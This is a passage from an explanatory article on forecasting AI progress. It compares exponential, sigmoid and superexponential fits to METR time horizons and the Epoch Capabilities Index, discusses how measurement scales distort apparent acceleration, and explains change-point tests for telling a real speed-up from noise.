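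They rejected the double exponential because it can always fit at least as well as an ordinary exponential, whether or not growth is really speeding up. When *c* is small, e^(*ct*) is approximately 1 + *ct*, and the double exponential becomes an ordinary exponential. They wrote that without evidence of levelling off, it is "essentially impossible" to predict when a logistic curve will plateau. They also noted that sophisticated models of growth towards infinity often have large uncertainties, as in a 2020 study of the world economy.

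This is mostly an argument for simplicity, and it is stronger for short forecasts than for long ones. A straight line can have a high *R*² even if the trend bends gently, especially when the data cover as many doublings as METR's do. When METR (2026) re-estimated its horizons with the January task suite, a straight line fit the points slightly less well than before.

### A sigmoid with its inflection point in the past

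Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR had dismissed the sigmoid too quickly. They fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of the 15 models that METR classed as state of the art, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before the date of their paper, so on this curve growth had already begun to slow. The logistic curve's mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential.

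The comparison is less decisive than it looks because it depends on how the curves were fitted. METR minimizes squared errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so predicting half the true value carries the same penalty for every model. Ge and colleagues minimized squared errors in minutes. A curve that predicts half of GPT-5's 138 minutes is then off by 69 minutes, for a penalty of 4,761, while predicting half of the first GPT-4's 5.4 minutes adds a penalty of only about 7. The penalty for the same proportional error grows with the square of the horizon. A curve could give GPT-2 a horizon of 5 minutes instead of 2 seconds, an error by a factor of 150, and receive a smaller penalty than for missing GPT-5 by 5%. The newest few models therefore determine the fit almost entirely.

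Ge and colleagues then scored both curves by squared error in minutes, which their sigmoid was fitted to minimize and METR's exponential was not. The seven models from the January tables show how much the fitting method can change this score. An exponential fitted to the logarithms of their horizons has a doubling time of 131 days and a mean squared error, in minutes, of about 800. An exponential fitted directly to the minutes has a doubling time of about 140 days and an error of about 230, which is 70% lower even though the type of curve is the same. But the second fit gives GPT-4o a horizon of 20 minutes, four times what METR measured, because errors on short horizons add little to the total squared error.

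Even a fair score would not settle which curve is right, because it would still be an *in-sample* error, measured on the same data used to fit the curve. The logistic family includes the exponential as a limiting case, approached as the ceiling becomes very large, so if both are fitted by minimizing the same error, the logistic can never do worse in-sample. A flexible enough curve could pass through all 15 points exactly and still be useless for predicting the sixteenth.

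### What the next models did to the sigmoid

New measurements are a better test. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. In METR's data at the time, o3, from April 2025, was at 94 minutes and GPT-5, from August, was at 138 minutes. A logistic curve that passes close to both and has its inflection point in June must have a ceiling between about 3 and 4.5 hours.

METR had already published one estimate above that range. On 19 December 2025 it added Claude Opus 4.5, which isn't among the 15 models, with a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. That estimate alone proved little because its confidence interval was so wide. On 20 February 2026, eleven days after the paper's date, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours. Even the lower end of its confidence interval, 5.3 hours, was above the ceiling. Adding Opus 4.6 to the data without refitting the curve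 raises the mean squared error from 27 to more than 12,000.

Part of the jump came from METR changing its task suite, and Fox pointed out in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that 12 hours was close to the most METR could measure. But the exponential came much closer. The line through the seven earlier models, extended to February 2026, gives about 7 hours, which is too low by less than one doubling. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more.

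Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* put the fit at the top of a list of slowdowns that forecasters had announced too early. The list also included official projections of solar power, which expected installations to level off year after year, and United Nations projections of falling birth rates. All exponential growth ends eventually, but that fact gives no date. For somebody who knows nothing about the causes of a trend, the essay suggests a rule of thumb called Lindy's law, by which a trend will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. If a trend has continued for *A* years, the chance that it ends within the next *B* years is

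*B* / (*A* + *B*).

Counting from 2019, AI progress had lasted seven years, so the chance that it would end within two years was 2/9, or 22%. This estimate depends heavily on when the present trend began. If the arrival of reasoning models in September 2024 started a new trend, that trend was only 20 months old when the essay was written, and the same formula gives about 55%.

The later horizons rule out the ceiling that Ge and colleagues estimated, but not the logistic shape, since a curve with a higher ceiling and a later inflection point could also fit the new data.

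### Base models multiplied by reasoning

Ge and colleagues were cautious about their result. They called continued exponential growth plausible and wrote that they aimed to show how fragile existing forecasts were. They acknowledged that they had evaluated everything in-sample, because there were too few models to do otherwise, and that comparing curves fitted with different measures of error was "not fair". *Position*, the version of their paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, has a firmer title, which states that AI capabilities are not increasing exponentially. The paper also calls for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

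Their more interesting argument concerns why growth might look exponential and then stop. They split a model's horizon into two parts. One is the ability of the base model, which comes from its size, its data and its general training. The other is its skill at *reasoning*, working through a problem step by step before answering, which developers began to train for explicitly with OpenAI's o1 models. The two parts multiply:

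*h* = *γ*₁ · *b*(*d*) · (1 + *γ*₂ · *r*(*d*)).

Here *d* is the release date, *b* is base ability, *r* is reasoning ability (zero for models without it), and the two *γ*s are constants. If *b* and *r* are both sigmoids, *r* can start rising quickly just as *b* levels off, so their product keeps rising steeply. The fitted inflection points were 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The mean squared error was 204 with sigmoids for both parts, compared with 2,875 with exponentials for both.

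Ge and colleagues also proved a more general result about a product of *k* identical sigmoids whose inflection points come at equal intervals. Before the first inflection point, the product grows exponentially at rate *k*. At a time *x* between the first and the last, it is roughly

exp(−(*α*/2) · (*k* − *x*/*α*)²),

where *α* is the interval between inflection points. The growth rate at that time is *k* − *x*/*α*, so it falls steadily to zero as one technology after another matures. Under this model, AI progress stays exponential only if new technologies keep arriving to replace the old ones.

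The model and METR's exponential gave similar forecasts until about July 2026, after which the model levels off. No plateau has appeared. In November, Kinniment and colleagues still described capabilities as "improving rapidly", and horizons on METR's harder suite were doubling about every 3.6 months. Some new technique may have added a third sigmoid, but if any continued growth can be explained by adding a sigmoid, the model can't predict anything without independent evidence of the new technique. Ge and colleagues left it to people who know the field to judge whether another breakthrough is likely.

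### Testing curves on later data

To avoid relying on in-sample error, an analyst can fit each curve to the earlier data and compare its predictions with the later data. *Expanding-window validation* does this repeatedly. The analyst fits the curves to the first few observations, scores their predictions, then adds the next observation and refits the curves, so every prediction is based only on earlier data.

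Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applied this method in April to four measures of capability:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022;
- the natural logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon;
- an index that combines several mathematics benchmarks;
- an index from WeirdML V2, a benchmark on which models write machine-learning code.

Epoch fitted eight curves to each. In the formulas, *y* is the index score or the logarithm of the horizon:

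- a single straight line, *y* = *a* + *bt*;
- two unconnected straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others;
- a straight line that may bend once, if a bend improves the fit enough to justify the extra constants;
- a line with a logarithmic term, *y* = *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*);
- a quadratic, *y* = *a* + *bt* + *ct*²;
- a power law, *y* = *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p*, with *p* above 1;
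- an exponential, *y* = *a* + *b* · e^(*ct*);
- a hyperbola, *y* = *a* + *b* / (*t*₀ − *t*).

The curve names can be misleading because *y* in METR's data is the logarithm of the horizon, so an exponential in *y* means the horizon grows double-exponentially. Epoch's power law also implies superexponential growth of the horizon, unlike the power law in the earlier table.

The first round for METR's data used models up to January 2024. The rounds for the other datasets started later, with WeirdML's starting only in January 2025, because every curve needed at least four or five points. Epoch measured prediction errors over several periods, from the next release to the next 12 months. It chose six months as the main test in advance, because that was long enough to be a real forecast but short enough to test on the short record.

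A burst of small improvements could also affect the result, since it adds many points without much progress. Epoch therefore prepared each dataset in four ways and reached the same main conclusions each time. One version used only models that beat all earlier ones, and another used only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two converted the best score so far into daily values, one by holding it constant until a better model came out and the other by drawing a straight line between successive records.

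On three of the four measures, the two separate lines predicted best. Reasoning models started higher than other models and then improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best. Epoch suggests that developers have not focused their recent training on conditions like WeirdML's, where a model gets five attempts and no external tools. But WeirdML V2 also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a break.

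On every individual measure, several superlinear curves performed almost as well as the best one, so Epoch could not give a precise growth rate. Epoch tested the ranking by repeating the comparison many times, each time leaving out one observation, or a tenth of the record for the daily data. It counted any curve that beat the original top-ranked curve in at least 5% of these repetitions as one of the best.

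A six-month test can't easily separate these curves. With the constants from the table of six curves, a 1-hour horizon grows in six months to 2.00 hours on the exponential, 2.09 on the double exponential and 2.16 on the hyperbola. Their later forecasts differ more. The two separate lines describe a single switch to faster exponential growth, while the accelerating curves imply that growth will keep speeding up and the new rate will soon be too low.

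Expanding-window validation also leaves one kind of hindsight in place. Each round fits the curves without the later scores, but Epoch chose the eight curves in 2026, when everybody knew that reasoning models had mattered. A forecaster in early 2024 would have had no reason to draw a separate line for them. The success of the two lines is therefore better evidence of what happened than of how well anyone could have predicted it. "Reasoning" is also a loose label for several changes that arrived within a few months, including the use of more computing power while models answer and more *reinforcement learning*, or training by trial and reward.

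None of the eight curves has a ceiling. Epoch restricted the last five so that they could speed up or stay straight but never slow down, and only the split line and the bent line could show a slower pace in recent data. The comparison is therefore strong evidence that a single straight line since 2023 is too slow for three of the measures, but it wasn't designed to detect an approaching plateau. Those three measures also mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works especially well.

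### Why horizons might have to reach infinity

The main theoretical argument for superexponential growth comes from the definition of the time horizon. Suppose that developers build an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that can complete every task human experts can, of any length, at least half the time. Its 50% horizon would be infinite, because no task would be long enough to bring its success rate below 50%. Kwa and colleagues conclude that if such a system ever exists, the long-term trend must be faster than exponential, because an exponential is finite at every date. An infinite horizon would mean only that the system keeps up with human experts as tasks get longer, not that it is all-powerful.

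The argument depends on what happens to success rates on very long tasks. METR scores a model on whether it finishes the task, not on whether it does better than a person. If the model's success rate eventually drops below 50% as tasks lengthen, its horizon is finite, even if it beats every human. The *AI 2027* forecasters made this point in a passage that titotal quotes, and doubted that horizons would ever become infinite. They argued that extremely long horizons would still lend some support to superexponential growth. Titotal rejects the idea of an infinite horizon because it would include tasks that take humans infinite time.

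Even if the conclusion is right, growth could stay exponential for many more doublings and curve upwards only shortly before AGI. One argument about the timing is that AI will speed up AI research, which Kwa and colleagues thought likely to happen on a substantial scale once horizons reached tens of hours. They also expected limits on computing power to slow the trend somewhat. Training models to take long sequences of actions could keep raising the growth rate, or it could have been a one-time boost.

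Another argument is that later doublings are easier. *AI 2027* guesses that going from one-week to one-year tasks might be about twice as easy as going from one-hour to one-week tasks, because long tasks mostly need the same few skills, such as planning and correcting mistakes. Titotal doubts this, especially for language models, because they learn from examples. Tutorials for short tasks are common, but a year-long project usually requires someone with years of experience. Neither side has measurements on year-long tasks.

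### The curve in AI 2027

*AI 2027* models easier doublings by making each doubling of the time horizon take 10% less time than the one before. Its curve starts in 2025 with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Each of its forecasters gave this curve a probability of roughly 40%, and an exponential about the same.

If the first doubling takes *T*₀ and each later one is shorter by a fraction *α*, then *n* doublings take

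*T*₀ + *T*₀(1 − *α*) + … + *T*₀(1 − *α*)^(*n* − 1) = *T*₀ · (1 − (1 − *α*)^*n*) / *α*.

Solving for *n* gives the horizon at time *t*:

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀ · (1 − *αt*/*T*₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − *α*)).

The exponent is negative (about −6.6 when *α* is 10%), so the horizon becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero, at *t* = *T*₀/*α*. With the forecasters' values, this happens after 45 months, or in autumn 2028 if the count starts in January 2025. The date would be mid-2032 with *α* at 5% and mid-2027 with *α* at 15%. The original model nevertheless used 10% in every simulation, although the caption of a graph published with the scenario said that each doubling gets 15% easier.

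The starting horizon *h*₀ does not appear in *T*₀/*α*, so, as titotal points out, a model that began with a horizon of one nanosecond would reach infinity on the same day. This is less absurd if the ease of a doubling depends on how capable AI already is, because an AI with a nanosecond horizon should then start with a much longer doubling time. But to use that defence, the forecaster must know how doubling times depend on capability, which the data don't show.

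Titotal also found that the supposedly exponential alternative was superexponential. The forecasters assumed that AI would speed up research and applied this to both curves, so the simulations never included a plain exponential. They also cited the shrinking delay between finishing a model and releasing it as a reason to expect superexponential growth. But a shrinking delay makes past progress look faster than it was, which counts against their conclusion. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, agreed to remove the argument.

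The most general objection is that the data don't determine which superexponential curve is right. Titotal fitted the *AI 2027* formula to METR's horizons, leaving out the research speed-up, and then fitted another superexponential curve with the same number of constants. The two curves were almost indistinguishable over the years with data, but by 2030 the first gives an infinite horizon and the second a horizon of a few months.

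METR's January note on the limitations of time horizons, written by one of the original paper's main authors, takes a similar view. It accepts there is a good argument for eventual superexponential growth. But in the AI Futures Project's later model, changing the constant that sets how much easier or harder each doubling becomes can move the forecast for the first fully automated programmer anywhere between 2028 and 2050, and there is little data for estimating that constant.

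How closely *AI 2027* matches later evidence depends on what is measured. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace is right, the speedup of AI research from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Naam (2026) found in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the scenario's 80% horizons were more than 100 times as long as those on real work inside OpenAI and Google.

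## Does acceleration depend on the scale of measurement?

Whether a trend bends upwards depends partly on the units of the vertical axis. On a linear axis, METR's time horizons curve sharply upwards, while Epoch's index rises in nearly a straight line, although both cover much the same models and years. To know which shows the real pace of AI progress, an analyst would need a scale on which one unit means the same amount of progress everywhere. Temperature in degrees Celsius has such a scale, since the step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30, but a ranking doesn't, since the gap between first and second place can be any size.

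### Three models on two scales

Ho and colleagues, who developed the method behind the ECI, published capability scores for well-known models. They also fitted a formula that converts a score *C* into an approximate time horizon in minutes:

horizon = e^(3.69*C* − 4.58).

The table below applies the formula to three OpenAI models released about four months apart.

| Model | Released | Capability score | Gain | Horizon from the formula | Gain |
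|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 2.28 | | 46 minutes | |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.51 | 0.23 | 108 minutes | 62 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.65 | 0.14 | 181 minutes | 73 minutes |

Progress slowed on the capability scale but sped up in minutes, even though the formula only converts the scores to minutes. The capability gain per month fell from 0.053 to 0.038, while the gain in minutes per month rose from 14 to 20, so the slightly unequal gaps between releases don't explain the difference.

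The same thing can happen with any *strictly increasing* rescaling, meaning one that always gives a higher score a higher new value. Let *y* be a score and *z* = *g*(*y*) the same score on the new scale. If *y*′ is the rate at which *y* changes over time and *y*″ is its acceleration, then

*z*′ = *g*′(*y*) · *y*′

*z*″ = *g*″(*y*) · (*y*′)² + *g*′(*y*) · *y*″.

When *y* rises in a straight line, *y*″ is zero, so whether *z* speeds up or slows down depends only on the curvature of *g*. The models' ranking stays the same either way because *g* preserves the order of their scores.

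A smooth rescaling can't create or remove a sudden change in slope. At a change-point, the date on which the slope changes, *y*′ jumps but *y* doesn't. The factor *g*′(*y*) is therefore the same just before and just after, so it cancels out of the *slope ratio*, the new rate divided by the old one. But AI models come out too rarely for anyone to measure the slope right at the change-point. Analysts have to average over many months on each side, and *g*′(*y*) does change over those months. A scale whose own slope changes suddenly can also introduce a change-point into a trend that has none.

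### How Epoch joins benchmarks into one index

The ECI uses *item response theory*, a set of statistical models that estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. Schools use it to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the core formula:

expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* = σ(*α*_*b* · (*C*_*m* − *D*_*b*)).

Here σ is the S-shaped logistic function that METR also uses, *C* is the model's capability (its ECI), *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is the benchmark's slope. A model should score 50% when its capability equals the difficulty, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, have the same difficulty (145.4) but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. To go from 20% to 80%, a model must gain about 35 ECI points on WeirdML but only about 13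 on ARC-AGI.

Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks, so models with no benchmark in common can be compared. Suppose an easy benchmark and a hard one both have a slope of 1. Model X is tested only on the easy one and scores 50%, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. Model Y scores 88% on the easy benchmark, which puts its capability 2 units above X's, and 27% on the hard one, which puts that benchmark's difficulty 1 unit above Y's capability. Model Z is tested only on the hard benchmark and scores 73%, so its capability is 1 unit above that benchmark's difficulty and 4 units above X's.

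The index joins 41 benchmarks in this way, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. In practice the slopes are unknown too, so each benchmark needs several models in common with others. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once. It doesn't use release dates in the estimation, so the method doesn't force the index to follow a straight line over time.

### What fixes the size of a point

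Benchmark scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving every benchmark's slope. Epoch fixes the scale by making the difficulties add up to zero and the slopes multiply to one, then shifts and stretches it to put its two reference models at 130 and 150. This last step affects claims about pace no more than switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit would, because a straight trend line stays straight and the ratio of two trend slopes doesn't change.

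Whether a point near 110 represents the same gain in capability as a point near 160 depends on a stronger assumption, that scores on every benchmark follow a logistic curve. On that curve, going from 85% to 95% takes three times the gain in capability of going from 50% to 60%. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, on which the two gains are equal. The straight line predicted held-out scores about as well (*R*² of 0.868, versus 0.864 for the logistic curve), so the data gave little reason to prefer either.

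This choice probably affects the long-run trend less than it affects the gap between two neighbouring models, because many benchmarks overlap at each level and their distortions partly average out. But if the shape of the curve changed steadily from easy benchmarks to hard ones, the distortions would not average out and could bend the whole trend. The scores are too sparse and noisy to rule this out.

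Epoch AI treats a change in the ECI's slope as a sign that progress has sped up or slowed down, but warns that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points.

### Human time and difficulty for AI

Unlike the ECI, time horizons use a unit from outside the benchmarks, hours of human work, which readers can understand without knowing any AI models. This leaves open whether equal steps in human time are equal steps in difficulty for AI. METR's logistic curve assumes that equal steps on a log scale of human time are, so each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), by the same amount.

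Drew Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at UC Berkeley, tested that assumption in their October 2026 reanalysis of METR's data. They replaced the straight line with

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α*_*j* − *β* · *f*(log₂ *t*),

where *α*_*j* is the ability of model *j*, *t* is the human time, and *f* is a spline that converts human time into difficulty for AI. The spline can't go down, and all 26 models share it. A second version gives each task its own difficulty, scattered around the spline, and allows for the fact that repeated attempts at a task tend to end the same way. If attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts would be all passes or all failures. The real figure is 83%.

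The spline is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

To check that the spline wasn't just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian hid a fifth of the task families at a time and predicted the results on them. Both versions of the spline predicted better than a logistic curve with a shared slope on all 12 measures. Much of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide, so the flat stretch has little effect on estimates for the recent frontier.

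It matters more for growth between 2023 and 2025. In METR's January figures, the horizon doubled 6.5 times from the first GPT-4, at 3.5 minutes, to Claude Opus 4.5, at 320 minutes, and almost half of those doublings were below 30 minutes. From GPT-4o, at 5 minutes, to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 60 minutes, nearly three quarters of the doublings were below 30 minutes. Taken literally, these horizons would mean that much of the growth was easy to achieve.

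But METR estimates the task length at which each of these models' success falls to 50% by fitting a straight line to the model's results on tasks of every length, rather than measuring it directly, so the horizons mostly reflect overall ability. Nguyen and Fithian almost reproduced METR's series (*R*² = 0.996) by just shifting and stretching their ability estimates *α*_*j*. Their own time horizons matched it less closely.

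METR's chart can therefore be a good record of ability even where its labels in minutes are wrong. The ability estimates rise in nearly the same pattern as the horizons, so the flat stretch doesn't explain the steep growth after GPT-4o. The flat stretch does make statements such as "GPT-4o could do 5-minute tasks" unreliable, because when success hardly changes with task length, a small error in the success rate moves the 50% point a long way. Some of the new horizons fall outside METR's 95% intervals. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential pattern, and they point out that it comes from the data, since release dates aren't used to fit the horizons.

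They also warn against assuming that the relationship stays straight beyond METR's longest tasks, which take people about 30 hours. If it flattened again among week-long tasks, horizons would grow quickly with little improvement in ability, and if it steepened, they would grow slowly even with large improvements. In other fields, human time may not predict difficulty at all. METR found only a weak relationship between human time and AI success in video understanding.

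### Capability has no natural unit

A broader objection is that no scale can show the true pace of progress, because capability has no natural unit. Someone who types 80 words a minute is twice as fast as someone who types 40, but not twice as good a writer. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (Lizka, 2026) compares benchmarks to funhouse mirrors that stretch some parts of the range and compress others. A rise of 20 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems, could mean that a model has improved broadly at mathematics or that it has learned one skill that lets it solve 60 similar problems.

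Minutes are also an odd unit of capability. METR's time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 is more than twice its time horizon for Opus 4.5. If capability were proportional to minutes, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

The exponential growth in AI time horizons may even come from how long tasks take people, which tends to multiply by a constant factor with each step in difficulty. If each step doubles the human time, an AI that progresses through the steps at a steady pace will have an exponentially growing horizon.

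This also affects how much the two main indices confirm each other. Epoch AI found that growth in both the ECI and METR's horizons sped up around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. The two indices use different methods, but their agreement may not be independent evidence, because it could reflect a shared artefact of how people build tests. Designers write new benchmarks when the old ones stop separating the best models, so test design follows model progress. Lizka suspects that 20 benchmarks with the same trend might be worth only about three independent data points.

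Many benchmarks from 2024 onwards test mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, the skills developers trained reasoning models for. In the ECI, the slopes of these newer benchmarks are on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones. The formula corrects for steeper slopes, but only if all benchmarks measure the same ability and follow the same type of curve. If the mix of tests shifts towards what the newest models do best, the index can accelerate even when progress on a fixed mix is steady.

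METR's suite similarly combines very short tasks, which take a single action, with longer ones, which take many. If a model's reliability on single steps improves from 90% to 95%, its success rate rises by 5 points on a one-step task, but from 35% to 60% on a task that needs ten correct steps in a row. Longer tasks can therefore show larger differences between similar models, and steady progress can look faster once models reach them.

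WeirdML fits this explanation because it is a single benchmark with a gentle slope and its trend didn't speed up. It fits equally well with Epoch's explanation that developers hadn't trained their models for WeirdML's conditions. Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis doesn't settle the question because it assumes that a gain in ability raises the log-odds of success equally on every task. A more direct test would be to refit the ECI using only benchmarks older than the models they score. If the speed-up disappeared, the choice of benchmarks would probably be the cause. For now, the two indices are weaker evidence than two independent confirmations would be, but the speed-up may still be real.

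### Prediction without a true unit

One reply is that a scale can be useful for forecasting whatever its units mean. A commenter on *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* asked when extrapolating a straight line gives good predictions, and suggested that it might do so even on an axis that someone has transformed to make past data fall on a line. If so, an analyst can forecast the next score without deciding how much capability a point represents.

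The ECI's method also has some predictive value outside its own benchmarks. Ho and colleagues' capability scores predicted the logarithm of METR's horizons with an *R*² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 individual benchmarks that had enough data. Some of this correlation would be expected anyway, because any two measures that rise over time will be correlated.

A forecast score still has to be converted into practical terms before anyone can act on it. Ho and colleagues extended their trend to a capability score of about 4.4 in October 2028, which they converted into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a range from 2.6 to 30 weeks. But they had fitted the conversion to models with horizons of a few hours at most, so the result depends on the same relationship holding for tasks hundreds of times longer.

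Another reply is that a scale only needs to track something people care about. Employers pay for work by the hour, so the length of task an AI can complete has some practical meaning. For this reason, Lizka is more comfortable with time horizons than with most benchmarks. Lizka also recommends data on AI use and economic effects, although these are slower to appear and harder to measure.

Both replies are good reasons to keep using the scales, but neither shows that the scales measure capability in general. Later data can confirm or refute the claim that the horizon on METR's software tasks doubles every four months, because the horizon is measured in minutes. Testing the claim that AI becomes twice as capable every four months would first require defining capability and explaining how it relates to minutes.

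### What survives rescaling

A strictly increasing rescaling changes the distances between scores but not their order or their dates. In Epoch's index, GPT-6 Astra stays ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 under any such rescaling, although the size of its lead, currently two points, depends on the scale. The date on which one developer's best model overtakes another's also stays the same.

The delay between two developers at equal scores also doesn't depend on the scale. If one company reaches in August a score that another reached in April, it is four months behind on every scale. Comparing the time each company takes to get from 130 to 150 likewise gives the same result on any scale, because both cover the same range. In practice, two models rarely have exactly the same score, so analysts have to interpolate between releases. The estimated delay then depends on the scale, but only across the gap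 between neighbouring models. Delays stop being informative once every developer reaches the benchmark's ceiling.

Rankings can still change when the mix of benchmarks changes. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, adds groups of people to the comparison. Most people do almost perfectly on ARC-AGI's puzzles and little better than chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while many AI models do the reverse, so no single index can produce both rankings. Estimating four separate abilities predicted held-out scores better than estimating one, though the data were so sparse that the analysis needed extra assumptions about which test-takers should be stronger. The best models had already passed every human group on scientific knowledge but were still behind human experts on abstract puzzles. The central forecast had them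 catching up on those puzzles with experts in the relevant field in spring 2027.

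## How can a change of pace be told from noise?

Even if AI improved at a perfectly steady pace, its record would contain fast and slow stretches, because some models are above the trend for their date and others are below it. Anyone who searches the record afterwards for a fast stretch will therefore find one. Economists face the same problem with growth figures, and analysts of AI trends have borrowed most of their tests from economics.

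### A line with a hinge

The simplest model of a change of pace consists of two straight lines that meet at a *change-point*, the date *τ*:

*y* = *a* + *b* · *t* + *c* · max(0, *t* − *τ*).

Before *τ*, the last term is zero, so the slope is *b*. After *τ*, the slope is *b* + *c*, so the slope ratio is (*b* + *c*) / *b*. If the analyst already has a date in mind, ordinary linear regression gives the other three constants. Otherwise, the analyst fits the model at many dates and keeps the date with the smallest *residual sum of squares* (RSS).

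Epoch AI fitted this model to the ECI. It extended the index back to December 2021, kept the 17 models that had set a new record by December 2025, and tried 5,000 dates, leaving out the first and last tenth of the period. The best-fitting date was 8 April 2024. The ECI rose by 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 points a year after it, a slope ratio of 1.85, which Epoch describes as a 90% acceleration. In METR's time horizons, Epoch found a 40% speed-up from October 2024.

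The hinge reduces the RSS of the 17 ECI scores from 237 to 138. Some reduction was certain, because a straight line is a hinge with *c* = 0. The reduction is evidence of a change of pace only if noise alone would rarely produce one this large.

### A date fixed in advance

If the analyst chose the date before looking at the scores, the *Chow test* gives the answer. It compares the reduction in RSS with the scatter that remains:

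*F* = (RSS₀ − RSS₁) / (RSS₁ / (*n* − 3)),

where RSS₀ belongs to the straight line, RSS₁ to the hinge, and *n* is the number of points. If the pace never changed, *F* exceeds 3.84 in only 5% of large samples. For 17 points, the threshold is 4.60.

An obvious date to test is 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. A hinge on that date leaves an RSS of 159, so

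*F* = (237 − 159) / (159 / 14) = 6.9.

Noise alone would produce a value this large about 2% of the time. But the test is valid only if the date was chosen independently of the scores, and o1 became famous partly because it scored so well.

### Why searching raises the bar

A search gives noise many chances to look like a break. If an analyst tested ten unrelated dates at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. Neighbouring dates aren't unrelated, since they divide the record in almost the same way, so the real calculation is harder. Andrews (2003), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, gives the thresholds for the *supremum test*, which uses the largest *F* from the whole search. For a change in one coefficient, they are:

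| Dates searched | 5% critical value |
|---|---|
| One date, fixed in advance | 3.84 |
| Middle 20% of the record | 6.40 |
| Middle 50% | 7.87 |
| Middle 70% | 8.68 |
| Middle 80% | 9.11 |
| Middle 90% | 9.71 |

Epoch searched the middle 80%, so its threshold is 9.11. At the best date, 8 April 2024, *F* is 10.0. The likelihood-ratio version of the test, which uses the same table, gives 9.2. Either result would be very strong evidence of a change if the date had been fixed in advance, but because Epoch searched for the date, both only just exceed the threshold.

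The table also assumes a large sample. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, shows how much this can matter even with about 200 quarterly observations of US economic growth, compared with Epoch's 17 observations. The supremum test gave a *p*-value of 0.008, meaning that noise would produce such a large result less than 1% of the time. Hansen then created artificial records with similar noise and no break, and searched each in the same way. Based on these records, the *p*-value rose to 0.106, and the break was no longer significant.

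Andrews's thresholds apply to data whose explanatory variables fluctuate around a stable level, but a trend line's explanatory variable is time, which only increases. For two lines that have to meet, the large-sample threshold is lower, a little under 7 by a standard approximation, because moving the point where they meet by a few weeks hardly changes the fit. With only 17 evenly spaced points, the same approximation gives about 9.5. Epoch's break is therefore borderline at the 5% significance level under any of these thresholds.

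Andrews's thresholds also perform poorly when some observations are much noisier than others, as *Testing Parameter Stability* (O'Reilly and Whelan, 2005) found. ECI scores differ in this way. Epoch's interval for Gopher, a 2021 DeepMind model, runs from 82 to 110, while its interval for Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, runs only from 152 to 158.

### Several breaks and wandering trends

A trend can also change more than once. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (Casini and Perron, 2018) reviews the standard method, which Perron developed with the econometrician Jushan Bai. It fits each segment of the record separately and chooses the break dates that give the smallest total RSS. Each segment must contain a minimum share of the data, so that the method can't create a separate segment for every unusual observation.

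To decide how many breaks there are, Casini and Perron recommend starting with a *double maximum test*, which compares no breaks with any number up to a limit, usually five. If it finds a change, the analyst can test whether adding another break improves the fit enough, and repeat until it doesn't. Starting with a test for a single break can miss a trend that speeds up and later returns to its old pace. Looking for the largest break first and then searching the rest of the record is also unreliable for trend lines, although it works for many other kinds of data.

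Seventeen points are too few for this method to fit many breaks. Two breaks would leave about six models per segment, and fitting the three joined lines would require estimating six constants.

The tests described so far also assume that each model's deviation from the trend is independent of the others, which may not be true in AI development. When a company discovers a better training method, its later models usually keep the benefit and its competitors copy the method, so one lucky discovery can raise every later score. When luck accumulates this way, the trend wanders and often looks as if it has bent. Casini and Perron describe tests that work whether luck fades or accumulates, but they need a series long enough to estimate how strongly one deviation carries over to the next.

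### The Bayesian information criterion

Instead of testing for a break, an analyst can compare models with and without one. The *Bayesian information criterion* (BIC) measures how badly a model fits and adds a penalty for each constant:

BIC = *n* · ln(RSS / *n*) + *k* · ln *n*,

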